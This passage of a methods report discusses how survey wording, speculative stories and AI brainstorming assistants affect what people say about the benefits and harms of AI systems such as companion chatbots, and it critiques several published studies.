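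Across the five personal uses, 84% of the answers favoured development, almost the same as in the earlier survey. This is only weak evidence that it makes little difference whether the verdict comes before or after the reasons, because the two surveys had different participants and different uses. The personal uses were also probably popular to begin with, because the researchers had adapted them from ones that members of the public had proposed in earlier studies. For the five jobs, only 59% of the answers were favourable. The choice of use case therefore made a difference of 25 percentage points, and nobody has shown that the order of the questions matters nearly as much.

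The two columns also show that "Should somebody develop this?" and "Would you use it?" are different questions. More people would allow an AI telemarketer to exist than would listen to one. Plenty of people may approve of the companion chatbot for a lonely neighbour but be horrified at the thought of needing it themselves. A company that asks only the first question could wrongly take approval as a sign that people would use its product.

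A drawback of putting the verdict first is that someone who has just said yes has to explain why the system should be developed but isn't asked an equivalent question about harm. Harms can still come up in the answer about conditions, and often did. Of those answers, 53% concerned how well the system works and 42% concerned its effects on society. But the form has no obvious place for a harm that someone considers serious yet worth accepting. The bus driver might write that he would change his mind if the chatbot gave medical advice, and never mention his brother's grandson.

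### Why the wording can change the answer

Three lines of psychological research give reasons to expect the wording of a question to affect the answers. One concerns how feelings shape judgement. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argued that people often judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology from a general good or bad feeling about it. In one experiment, students read a short text that described either the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low, then rated both the benefits and the risks. Texts that described the benefits as high tended to lower the ratings of risk, even though they gave no information about risk.

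If a company opens its survey with a paragraph from the marketing department, respondents may therefore report less harm because they like the product better, even if the paragraph contains nothing false and never mentions harm. A grim introduction would have the opposite effect. In another experiment in the same paper, Finucane and colleagues found that time pressure strengthened the link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk, which is a reason not to hurry respondents.

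If respondents in the company's own data rate more beneficial uses as less risky, their feelings could be the reason. They could also be judging accurately, since some uses do offer large benefits at little risk. To separate the two explanations, the company would have to randomly vary how it describes the benefits and see whether the answers about harm change too.

A second explanation, query theory, concerns the order in which people consider things. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, used it to explain why people who own a coffee mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as other people require to go without one. On their account, people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, and thinking about the first makes it harder to recall thoughts relevant to the next. Owners start with what is good about the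 mug, while people choosing between the mug and cash start with what is good about the cash. When the researchers had people list their thoughts in the opposite order, the price difference disappeared.

Query theory predicts that starting the Particip-AI questions with benefits would push people towards approval. Someone who first thinks of company at four in the morning might find it harder to think of the grandson. But the theory gives more weight to early thoughts, so it does not explain why the last answers best predicted the verdict. If those answers mattered more because they were fresh, the order of the questions had two different effects, and both may have favoured development.

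The third concerns the number of reasons. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless, Strack and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had more evidence of their assertiveness. Six examples come to mind fairly easily, but the last few of twelve are hard to recall, and people seem to have taken this difficulty as a sign that they couldn't be very assertive.

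Asking survey respondents to list ten harms of a companion chatbot could leave them less worried than asking for three, because someone who runs out at seven may conclude that the chatbot is fairly safe. Asking for ten benefits could make people less keen on it for the same reason. Long lists can still be useful, since the seventh harm might be one that nobody else thought of, but a company should be careful about asking people how worried they are immediately after they write one.

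None of these experiments concerned AI. Neither of the surveys by Mun and colleagues varied the tone of the description, the order of the questions about one use or the number of reasons, so they don't show whether the same effects occur when people are asked about AI. Judging a chatbot for a widower is also quite different from making judgements about mugs or personality, and people may have firmer opinions about it or hardly any opinion at all.

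Effects of order can also be small. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) measured them in a Facebook survey that had asked its questions in random order. A question's position made little difference to the answers, though this analysis covered only the roughly 30% of people who finished the survey. In only about 10% of the possible pairs did one question show any influence on the next. Order is more likely to matter when a verdict comes straight after the reasons for it than in most pairs of questions, but a different order wouldn't necessarily have reversed the company's results.

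### Describing the use, with or without a failure

Question writers must also decide how much to tell people about what might go wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) varied this in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. In August 2025 they recruited 960 people in the United States and gave each person one of 24 short scenarios about Waso, a fictional chatbot. They used a made-up name to keep opinions about ChatGPT and other real products out of the answers as far as possible. Two scenarios illustrated each of 12 ways generative AI can fail, and many of the scenarios came from real incidents.

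Participants were randomly assigned to read about either a use alone or a use and a failure. In one scenario, for example, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask Waso for nut-free recipes. Half of the people assigned to this scenario read only that and had to say what could go wrong. The other half also read that Waso had suggested a recipe containing a cereal with nuts, without any warning. Everyone then described a possible consequence and rated how likely it was. The 24 scenarios each had two versions, making 48 conditions of about 20 people each.

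Of the people who had to think of a failure themselves, 28% named poor output, such as text that sounds robotic, and 27% named hallucination, in which a system presents something false as fact. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way companies collect and use data, although both are common in reported incidents. They also rarely mentioned developers failing to explain a system's limits or to foresee how people will use it.

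Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise failures they can see in a chatbot's answers but are often unaware of failures that start with the developers' decisions. Their sample gives this some support, since 93% of participants had used generative AI and had presumably seen it make mistakes. The few who had never used it mentioned problems with data more often, and Li and colleagues suggest that such problems may be one reason some people avoid it.

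However, "unaware" is too strong, given how the question was worded. Participants had to describe "something" that could go wrong, so a person who knew of four problems could write down just one. A scenario about a nut-free dinner also gives participants little reason to think about how Waso's developers obtained their data. And because most scenarios cast the participant as the user, they may have discouraged thoughts of malicious use, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The survey measured what came to mind first. To find out what people don't know, the researchers would have had to ask for more failures, or describe each one and ask whether people had heard of it.

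The description of the use affected people's answers more clearly than the description of the failure. Two scenarios illustrated the same failure, a lapse of common sense. Participants wrote about bodily injury in the scenario about allergies, but about wasted time and false beliefs in the one where Waso tells the host of a trivia night that no African country begins with K. Within each scenario, people tended to name similar risks whether or not they had read about the failure. This suggests that a company that wants people's own ideas may only need to describe the use well, without disclosing the failure. But the comparison rests on about 20 people per version, and Li and colleagues did not test the similarity statistically.

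Concrete cases also brought out kinds of harm that general questions had missed. When participants explained their opinion of generative AI's overall impact earlier in the survey, 43% of the answers mentioned only positive things. The harms mentioned were mostly broad, such as job losses (13%), environmental damage (12%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). When given a scenario, participants also wrote about injuries, lost money and punishment at school or work. Part of the change must come from the question itself, since the later one asked directly for a problem or its consequences, while the earlier one let people explain why they were pleased.

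Asking about a narrow use of AI probably misses some harms too. Few people planning a dinner with AI will think about the electricity it uses, so a survey that asks only about specific uses could miss the environmental harm that one participant in eight or nine raised unprompted. A company that wants to hear about broad harms as well as those tied to particular uses needs to ask about AI in general and about specific uses.

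Li and colleagues also report that participants generally considered the failures and consequences likely, whereas an earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues had found that people thought most risks of chatbots unlikely. Li's team suggests that a realistic story makes a risk easier to take seriously. Another explanation is that many participants were rating something they had just thought of, and people asked for a possible problem will usually choose a believable one. That explanation doesn't apply to the failures that the researchers supplied, and ratings of those varied a great deal. Everybody who read about students using Waso to write their essays thought it very likely, but only one person said the same about Waso answering with gibberish.

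### Rules for the company's own questions

A question about benefits and harms should start with a specific, neutral description of the AI system. "An AI companion" could mean a toy, a therapist or a girlfriend. "A chatbot that talks by voice, at any hour, with people over 70 who live alone, and remembers what they tell it" gives everyone the same thing to think about, without praise or warnings. If the aim is to learn which benefits and harms people think of unprompted, the description should also leave out the claim that the chatbot "reduces loneliness", because that is one of the answers people might give.

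Next comes an open question about what might change, before anyone has mentioned benefits or harms. After that, half of the respondents should get the question about benefits first, and the other half should get the question about harms first. The order can still affect each person's answers, but splitting the sample keeps it from pushing all the results in one direction and lets the company see how large the effect is. Half of the sample should also be asked for their verdict at the start and the other half at the end. This is better than asking everyone twice, because people like to be consistent and their first verdict could influence their second.

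Benefits and harms need the same number of boxes. Three each is reasonable, and people needn't fill them all. The experiments on recall show that demanding many reasons can backfire, but they don't establish that three is the right number for AI. If the company wants a longer list for its impact assessment, it can ask "Can you think of any more?" after people have given their verdict, so that the effort of answering can't affect the verdict. Questions about misuse and failure can follow the general question about harm, each paired with a question about benefits, such as what good could come of uses that nobody planned.

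People also need a way to say that they have nothing to report. In Li and colleagues' survey, the question about consequences included the words "if any", and some participants could tick "I could not think of a possible consequence". The question about what could go wrong had no such wording, which implied that something could. Without such wording or an option to tick, a respondent who sees no harm must either invent one or leave the box blank, and researchers can't tell whether a blank means that the respondent saw no harm or was bored.

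"None" and "don't know" should be separate answers. The 16.6% in Particip-AI who saw no harm in doing without a technology were giving an opinion. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offered an "Unsure" option beside a scale from mostly positive to mostly negative effects on society, which separates undecided people from those who expect a balance of good and bad. The options should be the same for benefits and harms. If only the harm question offers "none", busy respondents will choose it to save time, and the chatbot will look safer than they think it is.

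All of these questions assume that only a chatbot's effects matter. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* notes that its own pilot survey made this assumption and suggests asking instead, "What rules should a beneficial AI technology follow?" Someone who thinks a machine should never say "I love you" may not be able to name a bad consequence, but one question about rules would let them express that view.

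The revised set could run as follows.

| Order | Question | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Here is a description of a chatbot. In your own words, what does it do, and for whom? | Nothing |
| 2 | Should a company offer it? (yes / no / unsure) | Half of the sample answers here, the rest at step 8 |
| 3 | What, if anything, might change in people's lives if many of them used it? | Nothing |
| 4 | Who might be better off, and how? (up to three answers / nobody / I don't know) | Before or after step 5, at random |
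| 5 | Who might be worse off, and how? (up to three answers / nobody / I don't know) | Before or after step 4, at random |
| 6 | What good or harm could come of it if people used it in ways the company had not planned? And if it made mistakes? | Good or harm first, at random |
| 7 | Suppose no company offered anything like it. What would people do instead? Who would be better off, and who worse off? | Better or worse first, at random |
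| 8 | Thinking about everything you have written, should a company offer it? (yes / no / unsure) | Only those who skipped step 2 |
| 9 | What would change your mind? | Nothing |
| 10 | Would you use it yourself? Why, or why not? | Nothing |
| 11 | Is there anything it should never do, whatever the results? | Nothing |
| 12 | Can you think of any other benefits or harms? | Benefits or harms first, at random |

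Step 7 replaces the awkward phrase "benefits of not developing", which a tired reader can easily misread as its opposite. Step 8 refers to everything the person has written, so that it doesn't remind them of only one answer. Some people who reach step 6 will have already covered the part about mistakes at step 5, and the company can let them skip it.

Twelve steps will take most people much longer than the seven minutes that Li and colleagues' participants typically needed. If the company has to shorten the survey, it should keep the description, steps 4 and 5 and one verdict, and give step 7 to only some of the sample. It should also test the questions on a few dozen people before paying for hundreds. Li and colleagues ran three pilots totaling 216 people and still found, after the main survey, that 20 participants had read the wrong description of one scenario, so they had to recruit 20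 more.

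## Using stories to prompt people's own ideas

People who can't picture a product in use give answers with little detail, even to careful questions. Someone who has never talked to a companion chatbot may write "privacy" and stop. A company could first show each respondent a short story, such as one about a widower whose chatbot takes his side against his daughter every night, and then ask what else might happen. The story might start people thinking, or they might just restate it.

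In *Speculative Model Risk in Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) used stories to prompt ideas from 18 people. They later expanded the study into the 45-person experiment in *Telling Speculative Stories*. An AI model wrote the stories, but participants had to name the harms and benefits themselves.

### Making the stories

The researchers collected 38 ideas for consumer health products from *Wired* magazine, companies' product descriptions and medical research papers. One product would estimate heart rate with a phone's camera. Language models then turned the ideas into stories in four steps.

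1. A model wrote a specification of the product, covering its task, its method and the data it needs.
2. From the specification, the model wrote ten use cases with different users, settings and patients. Each had seven parts: what the AI can do, who uses it, whom they use it on, the context, the expected benefit, the potential harm and the way things go wrong.
3. A model acted out each use case. It played all the characters, giving them private thoughts, actions and speech, while a "world agent" kept track of their surroundings. If a doctor opened a screen, the world agent supplied what the screen showed.
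4. A model condensed the record of the scene into a story of five sentences.

The researchers gave the model an example story to follow, in which a university therapist uses an app that estimates depression from a student's face. The student, Jordan, hides suicidal thoughts behind a smile, and the app reports a low risk. The therapist trusts the app, skips the questions about suicide and offers advice on time management.

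Acting out the scene first seems to produce better stories. Two graduate students compared these stories with ones a model wrote in a single step from a template. They preferred the acted-out version in 88% of pairs with Llama 3 and 76% with Gemma 3. However, readers may prefer a story without thinking harder because of it, and the experiment with participants did not compare acted-out stories with plainer ones.

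### The experiment

The 45 participants formed three groups of 15. Everyone filled in a model card for a system that nobody had built yet. They had to write at least two cases in which the system helped and two in which it did harm. For each case, they had to describe who used the system, what information it received, what it did and what happened as a result. They also suggested a remedy for each harmful case.

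One group worked unaided. A second group first read one positive and one negative story about the system. A third group read both stories and then spent 20 minutes talking to simulated experts, such as a nurse and an AI engineer. A language model played the experts, and a simulated moderator decided which of them spoke.

The story groups worked on one of three products. FaceVitals estimates heart rate, blood pressure and stress from a video of someone's face. SensiAI listens constantly to older people with dementia. CarbLens estimates the carbohydrate in a meal from a photograph. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to go beyond the stories if they could.

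### Measuring breadth with entropy

The researchers sorted the answers into types and calculated their Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly items are spread across categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers of type i, and the result is in bits. If every answer is of the same type, the entropy is 0. If the answers are spread evenly over n types, it is log₂ n, the highest value possible with n types.

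Suppose eight people each name one harm of the companion chatbot. Four say privacy, two say less contact with family and two say bad medical advice. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of types, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. Here it is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If five people had said privacy and the other three had each named something different, there would be four types, but the effective number would be only about 2.9. With two answers of each type, the effective number would be exactly 4.

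The experiment gave these results.

| | No story | Stories read | Stories discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm mentioned (out of 17) | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Entropy of harms (bits) | 2.329 | 2.927 | 3.701 |
| Effective number of harm types | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Benefits listed | 63 | 69 | 64 |
| Types of benefit mentioned (out of 18) | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| Entropy of benefits (bits) | 2.407 | 3.242 | 3.868 |
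| Effective number of benefit types | 5.3 | 9.5 | 14.6 |

All three groups listed between four and five harms per person, so the stories mainly affected which harms people wrote about. As new types of harm displaced familiar ones, entries about health and well-being, loss of service and privacy fell from 49 in the group without a story to 42 among readers and 29 in the discussion group.

A wider spread of answers is not obviously an improvement for a product that monitors people with dementia, since damage to their health may matter most. Entropy rises as answers spread out, whether the additional harms are grave or trivial. Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation. They use breadth as a sign of how widely people reflect and don't claim that every harm is equally plausible.

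### Checking the results

The abstract of the 2026 version overstates how narrow the unaided answers were. Zhao and colleagues write there that people without stories focused mainly on "privacy and well-being (79.1%)", but those two types made up 55% of the group's harms. The 79.1% also includes loss of service or benefit, which made up another 24%. The error may have occurred during revision, because the abstract of the 18-person version correctly gave 58.3% for privacy and well-being.

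The 2026 abstract also says that participants who engaged with stories spread their answers across all 17 types of harm, but only the discussion group did so. People who just read the stories mentioned ten. The researchers defined 21 types, but their results omit four of them, including environmental harm.

The reported significance tests greatly overstate the certainty of the results. Zhao and colleagues give a t-value with an absolute value of about 686 for the difference in harm entropy between the discussion group and the group without stories. A value that large is not believable with 45 participants. They repeatedly drew random samples from their data and seem to have treated each sample as a new observation. If so, they could have made the t-value as large as they liked by drawing more samples.

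A standard approximation that treats every listed harm as independent puts the discussion group about 8 standard errors above the group without stories, and the readers about 3.6 above it. These figures are too high because harms listed by the same person tend to be related. A better test would randomly reassign participants between the groups, keeping each person's harms together, and count how often the gap was as large as the real one. The discussion group's lead would probably remain statistically significant, but the readers' lead is less certain to.

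How the coders sorted the answers adds more uncertainty. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between coders that allows for chance, was about 0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the 18-person version, it was 0.46 and 0.48 respectively. Seven types of harm appeared only in the discussion group, but three of them had a single entry each, so one different decision by a coder could have removed any of those three. Random disagreement would affect every group's answers, so it cannot easily explain the whole gap, but coders could have widened the gap if they knew which group had written each answer.

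Of the 45 participants, 39 had a background in computing, data analysis or electrical engineering. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes the groups easier to compare, because the participants who read stories had similar backgrounds to those who didn't. That is reasonable, but nurses and patients might respond differently. A nurse who has often seen a machine misread a patient may think of that harm without reading a story.

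### Thinking or repeating?

The most serious objection is that participants may have copied harms from the stories they had just read. The instructions for generating the stories included a request for cases in which the AI made stereotyped predictions or ignored someone's culture, and a question about which symptoms it might misread because of a person's background or identity. A participant who read such a story and then wrote "stereotyping" would have increased the breadth of harms the group listed without having a new idea.

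The counts give this objection some support. Six of the 17 types concern identity or culture, including stereotyping, demeaning social groups and cultural harm. The group without stories made 2 entries of these types, the readers 12 and the discussion group 14. Without those six types, the effective number of harm types is 4.6 for the group without stories, 5.5 for the readers and 8.6 for the discussion group. The readers lose most of their advantage over the group without stories, while the discussion group keeps much of its lead.

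This doesn't prove that anyone copied. Someone who reads about Jordan's misleading smile might think of a new case of a similar problem, such as a patient whose face has not moved normally since a stroke. The instructions also mentioned violations of privacy, yet there were 14 entries about privacy in the group without stories, compared with 10 among readers and 8 in the discussion group. The group without stories also included all five participants listed as Black or Arab, so it did not lack people who might have experienced ethnic stereotyping themselves.

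Zhao and colleagues calculated entropy from each group's pooled answers, so copying could still make a group look more imaginative than its members are. If four people each read a story about the companion chatbot with a different type of harm and repeated that harm, their pooled answers would have an entropy of 2 bits, although none of them had thought of anything. The 15 participants in the discussion group each had a separate conversation and could have picked up different ideas from the simulated experts. Counting how many types of harm each person mentioned would help show whether individuals had broadened their thinking.

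The discussion group also had longer sessions, at about 45 to 55 minutes, compared with 40 to 50 for readers and 30 to 45 for people without stories. Its members could ask questions, use optional hints and consider "what if" scenarios from the system. They didn't list more harms than the readers, but the extra time may have helped them choose more varied ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of time, conversation, hints and the experts' own suggestions. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which products the group without stories assessed, so part of the difference may come from the products.

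Participants' comments don't settle the question either. Zhao and colleagues quote four people from the story conditions to show that stories helped participants connect harms to particular individuals. But in the list of 45 participants, all four participant numbers belong to people who saw no story, so there must be a labelling mistake. Two of the comments are about biased hiring software and deepfake videos, which are familiar from the news and have little to do with a health app.

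The researchers also created 150 simulated participants, each a language model with a short biography. The entropy of the harms they listed rose from 1.841 bits without stories to 2.208 with stories and 3.159 with discussion. Zhao and colleagues call this preliminary supporting evidence, but it doesn't show whether people think more widely after reading a story. If anything, it makes copying seem more likely. The discussions given to the simulated participants covered cultural bias, and cultural harm accounted for 34 of 193 entries in that condition and none in the other two, which would also happen if the models simply reused what they had just read.

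### A test for copying

The company could run an experiment to test whether stories prompt people's own ideas or whether people just copy the harms they read about. It would control which harms people see by using two stories about the companion chatbot. In one, a lawyer in a custody dispute obtains transcripts of a mother's conversations with the chatbot. In the other, a man follows the chatbot's advice about his medication and ends up in hospital.

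1. Randomly assign people to read the custody story, read the hospital story, read a plain list of both harms, or spend the same time describing the chatbot in their own words.
2. Ask everyone to list possible harms of the chatbot.
3. Have coders who don't know the groups compare each harm with both stories. They mark it as the same harm, the same type of harm with a different cause or victim, or unrelated.
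4. Ask everyone to list the harms of an unrelated system, such as software that assigns shifts to hospital porters, without any story or list.

Some people would mention courts whichever story they read, so overlap between a story and its readers' ideas doesn't by itself prove copying. The company needs to compare the readers of the two stories. If 60% of those who read the custody story mention courts and 15% of those who read the hospital story do, the custody story accounts for roughly 45 of the 60 percentage points.

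If story readers name more harms that appear in neither story than people who only described the chatbot, the stories have led them to new ideas. Comparing story readers with people who read the plain list shows whether the narrative mattered. People who read "lawyers could obtain the transcripts" might name just as many of these harms as those who read about the mother.

The unrelated system tests whether people learned a way of looking for harms. Someone who has read the custody story might ask who else could get the porters' data, and realise that a manager could use refused shifts to decide whom to dismiss. Coders should give little credit for the word "privacy" alone, because anyone could carry it over from the first task. If readers do no better on the unrelated system, the story may still have helped them with the chatbot, but there is no sign that it changed how they think in the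 long term.

To test the discussion as well, the company would need to keep the transcripts and record whether the participant or a simulated expert raised each harm first. It would also need more people. With 15 per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the number of types of harm raised per person only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same probability would take about 64 people per group.

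### Stories for people who think the exercise is pointless

Some participants need a reason to think about harm. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a technology organisation that was introducing responsible AI, meaning procedures for finding and reducing the harms of its systems. During about 22 hours of observation, they saw data scientists skip the sections on fairness or fill in forms only to satisfy a client. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that years of headlines about racial and gender bias had persuaded people that such problems affected other people's systems rather than their own.

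They responded with "sticky stories", named after *Made to Stick*, a book about memorable ideas. The stories had to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the reader's own project. In one, an AI system schedules repairs for the lifts in an office building. It learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance. The lift eventually breaks down and traps David, the only employee who depends on it, for hours.

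To produce such stories, a language model combined types of harm with people whom developers might overlook. It then rewrote its first attempts to make them less typical. Software grouped similar stories and drew from the smallest groups, which contained the unusual ones. A model then selected the most severe. In a test of 240 stories, an AI judge found 78% of the sticky stories surprising, compared with 35% of stories from a single prompt. Fewer of the sticky stories were relevant (89% against 98%), partly because some were overly dramatic.

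Nahar and colleagues then tested the stories on 29 practitioners. People who dislike ethics exercises rarely volunteer for them, so the researchers advertised the study as one on machine-learning evaluation and filtered out applicants who expressed strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant assessed a project of their own. They first answered one question about fairness without a story, then another with either two plain stories, which came from a single prompt, or two sticky ones of similar length.

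| Average per person | Plain-story group | Sticky-story group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

This comparison shows that the kind of story matters, which the healthcare experiment could not show. People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with plain ones. The paper's introduction gives the figure as ten times, which does not match these averages. People with sticky stories also added about four and a half times as many new categories, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for the first task and participants' experience (p < 0.001).

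But the ratio for new categories makes the advantage look larger than it was. The sticky-story group had named fewer categories in the first task, so it had more left to add. Over both tasks, its members named about 2.2 categories each, compared with 1.5 for the plain-story group. Comparisons between answers with and without a story are also weak, because the task with stories always came second, so practice could have improved the answers or tiredness could have made them worse.

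Copying is a problem here too. The story generator started from set types of harm, and the researchers classified participants' answers with a taxonomy that had helped supply those types. Anyone who repeated the harm in a story could therefore get credit for a new category. Nobody measured how closely the answers matched the stories.

Still, the recordings suggest that sticky stories led to less mechanical copying. One participant with plain stories asked whether to "just copy and paste" the most relevant one, and another wrote that the harm was as mentioned in the scenarios. Nahar and colleagues saw such attempts only in the plain-story group. One participant in the sticky-story group had dismissed stereotyping as irrelevant, but after reading a story, they drew on their own knowledge of their wife's country and decided that the problem could be real.

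The researchers also looked for signs of critical reflection in what participants said as they worked. Surprise was the most common sign, expressed by 17 participants, 15 of them in the sticky-story group. Since the researchers had designed those stories to be surprising, this mostly confirms that the design worked. A more informative result is that nine people in the sticky-story group connected a story to a past incident or a wider system, compared with four in the other group.

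The benefits seem to depend on who reads the stories. Five participants already advocated responsible AI, and the kind of story made little difference to them. An engineer who thinks a companion chatbot is harmless may gain more from a sticky story than a volunteer who already has many worries.

Evidence of a lasting effect is limited. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and got nine replies. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, while the three from the plain-story group reported little or no concrete change. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and no one checked their accounts.

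Severe stories may also distort what people believe. Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to see the harms as more probable, or their own products as less beneficial. The experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives suggest that a frightening story could affect both judgements. A company that uses sticky stories should therefore ask people to rate benefits and risks, and to list the harms they can think of, before they read one. It should lock those lists and separately record any harms people add after the story.

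## Deciding what an AI may contribute

Organisers choose a story before a session starts, but an AI model can contribute at any point. When the eight people cannot think of more harms the companion chatbot might cause, somebody could ask the model for another and get it within seconds. Researchers disagree about whether that helps.

AI-generated ideas may save participants effort and fill gaps in their thinking. Zhou and colleagues argue that people who start from a blank sheet tire themselves out listing obvious risks, such as loss of privacy, and have little energy left for indirect ones. But generated ideas may also replace the thinking that the exercise is meant to produce. Govers and colleagues write that teams come to understand a system's consequences by thinking of them, and that organisations need this deliberation to build a culture of safety. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs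 is an author of both papers, so the two arguments do not come from rival camps.

Much depends on whether the AI's ideas add to people's own or displace some of them. Suppose the eight people would write 30 harms unaided, and with an AI their board has 45. If the AI wrote 15 of those, people still wrote 30 themselves. If it wrote 25, people wrote only 20, so the AI displaced 10 harms they would otherwise have written. The total is the same in both cases, so organisers have to record who wrote each entry.

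### Tools that supply harms, uses and incidents

In 2023, Buçinca and colleagues presented AHA!, which writes examples of how a planned use of AI might fail and harm different stakeholders. Farsight, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, is for developers who are still trying out prompts for a language model. It finds news of past incidents related to the developer's prompt, and generates use cases, stakeholders and harms that the developer can explore and edit. Users can add their own ideas by editing, but an edited harm is still partly the AI's idea. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight studies of such tools, including these two, and found that all the tools assisted individuals and overlooked how teams work together.

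In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list uses of a technology and classify each one's risk under the EU AI Act. For facial recognition, it listed 138 uses in 46 areas of life and marked eight as unlikely. The list covered 96% of the uses the researchers had found in a review of published papers. Twelve AI developers and 13 compliance experts then judged most of the uses realistic, and said they rarely came across about half of them at work.

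The study by Herdel and colleagues shows that a model can write a useful list of AI uses, but participants were never asked to think of uses themselves, so it doesn't show how such a list affects people's own ideas. The compliance experts saw the AI's risk labels before judging them, and their majority verdict matched the label 94.5% of the time. Yet they agreed only moderately with one another, and Herdel and colleagues suggest that some may have defaulted to the AI's label. The online survey included a prohibited use falsely labelled "low risk", but only as one of three attention checks, and participants had to pass just two, so someone could accept the false label and stay in the study.

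The system in *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares a new product with records of 2,034 real incidents, using features such as the type of technology and its users, and shows the five most relevant. It adds a generated scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product, some risk ratings and possible remedies.

The 21 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, each diagrammed a plan for assessing a product's risks before they saw any recommendations. After exploring the incidents, they could revise it. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant's first diagram dealt with technical risks, and the revision added ethics and governance. The study had no control group and only the participants rated the plans, so the improvement could come from having a second try. Tang and colleagues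 say they cannot attribute it to the recommendations.

The order of the tasks was still a good choice, because the first diagram shows what each person thought of alone. The incidents also led participants to contribute reasoning of their own, because they disagreed with some suggestions and explained why these did not fit. One pointed out that a privacy case would not apply to a company that already had users' informed consent. Another thought a generated scenario had little to do with the incident behind it. The researchers used such comments to identify 13 more features for comparing incidents with products, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the country's laws.

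### Designing an assistant with its users

Govers and colleagues studied teams instead of individuals, with a companion chatbot as one of their two use cases. They began with five design workshops for 28 people. In the first two, 12 people brainstormed without AI and then said what they would want from it. Some liked the thought of AI acting as an extra team member and contributing ideas. The researchers built this with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, and it posted an idea on the team's online whiteboard every five to seven minutes.

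Sixteen other people tried this assistant in the next three workshops and found it intrusive. Discussion stopped while everyone read the new note, and one participant called the interruptions patronising. Participants preferred an assistant that waited for an invitation and gave hints, at least early on. They were not the people who had asked for the assistant, but organisers should still let people use such a tool before asking them what it ought to do.

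The final version responded only on request. It could give a hint of three to five words about something the team had neglected, write or refine a benefit, risk or remedy, sort notes into groups, and look up related incidents. Even the hints steered people, because the model's instructions suggested ten areas to look for, such as hackers, government regulation and environmental effects. A team that kept asking for hints might cover those areas mainly because the researchers had listed them.

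### Ten workshops with and without AI

The researchers then tested the assistant in ten workshops with 54 new participants. Of the six teams that assessed the chatbot, two used a futures wheel, two an empathy map and two a blank canvas, and one team in each pair had the assistant. The other four teams assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants, using only the wheel and the map. Each workshop lasted 105 minutes, and participants played developers at the company.

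Afterwards, five raters from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering scored each benefit, risk and remedy on scales such as plausibility, probability and novelty. The table shows the totals, and its last three rows show participants' own ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
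| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All entries | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Entries per person | 16.1 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Confidence in assessing risk | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Anxiety | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| Comfort with using or recommending the product | 2.74 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48% more entries, and raters found those entries better in most respects. Risks scored 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 3.56 without AI, and remedies scored 3.94, compared with 3.31. Govers and colleagues report no gain in novelty or in how specific the entries were to the chatbot, although their results show a small difference in the novelty of benefits (2.02 against 1.90 out of 3).

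Half of the 79 extra entries were benefits and only 16 were risks. A company that wanted the assistant mainly to find risks would have got 20% more of them, much less than 48%.

The gains for the kidney system were smaller. The paper reports 22% more entries, but its table shows 41% more (138 against 98). The 22% figure fits the benefits alone, which rose from 27 to 33. Neither percentage accounts for the three extra members in the teams with AI. Per person, the increase was about 11%. Three quarters of the extra entries were remedies. Raters judged the remedies from teams with AI slightly more effective than those from the other teams (3.85 against 3.68 out of 5). They also rated the risks as more specific to the kidney system and the benefits as less specific to it. Most other ratings did not differ significantly.

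Govers and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that an AI helps most when the team knows enough to build on its suggestions, but they did not compare experts with beginners. They list nobody from health or life sciences in the kidney teams, so a kidney specialist or a patient waiting for a transplant might have got much more from the assistant, or needed it much less.

### Did people think more?

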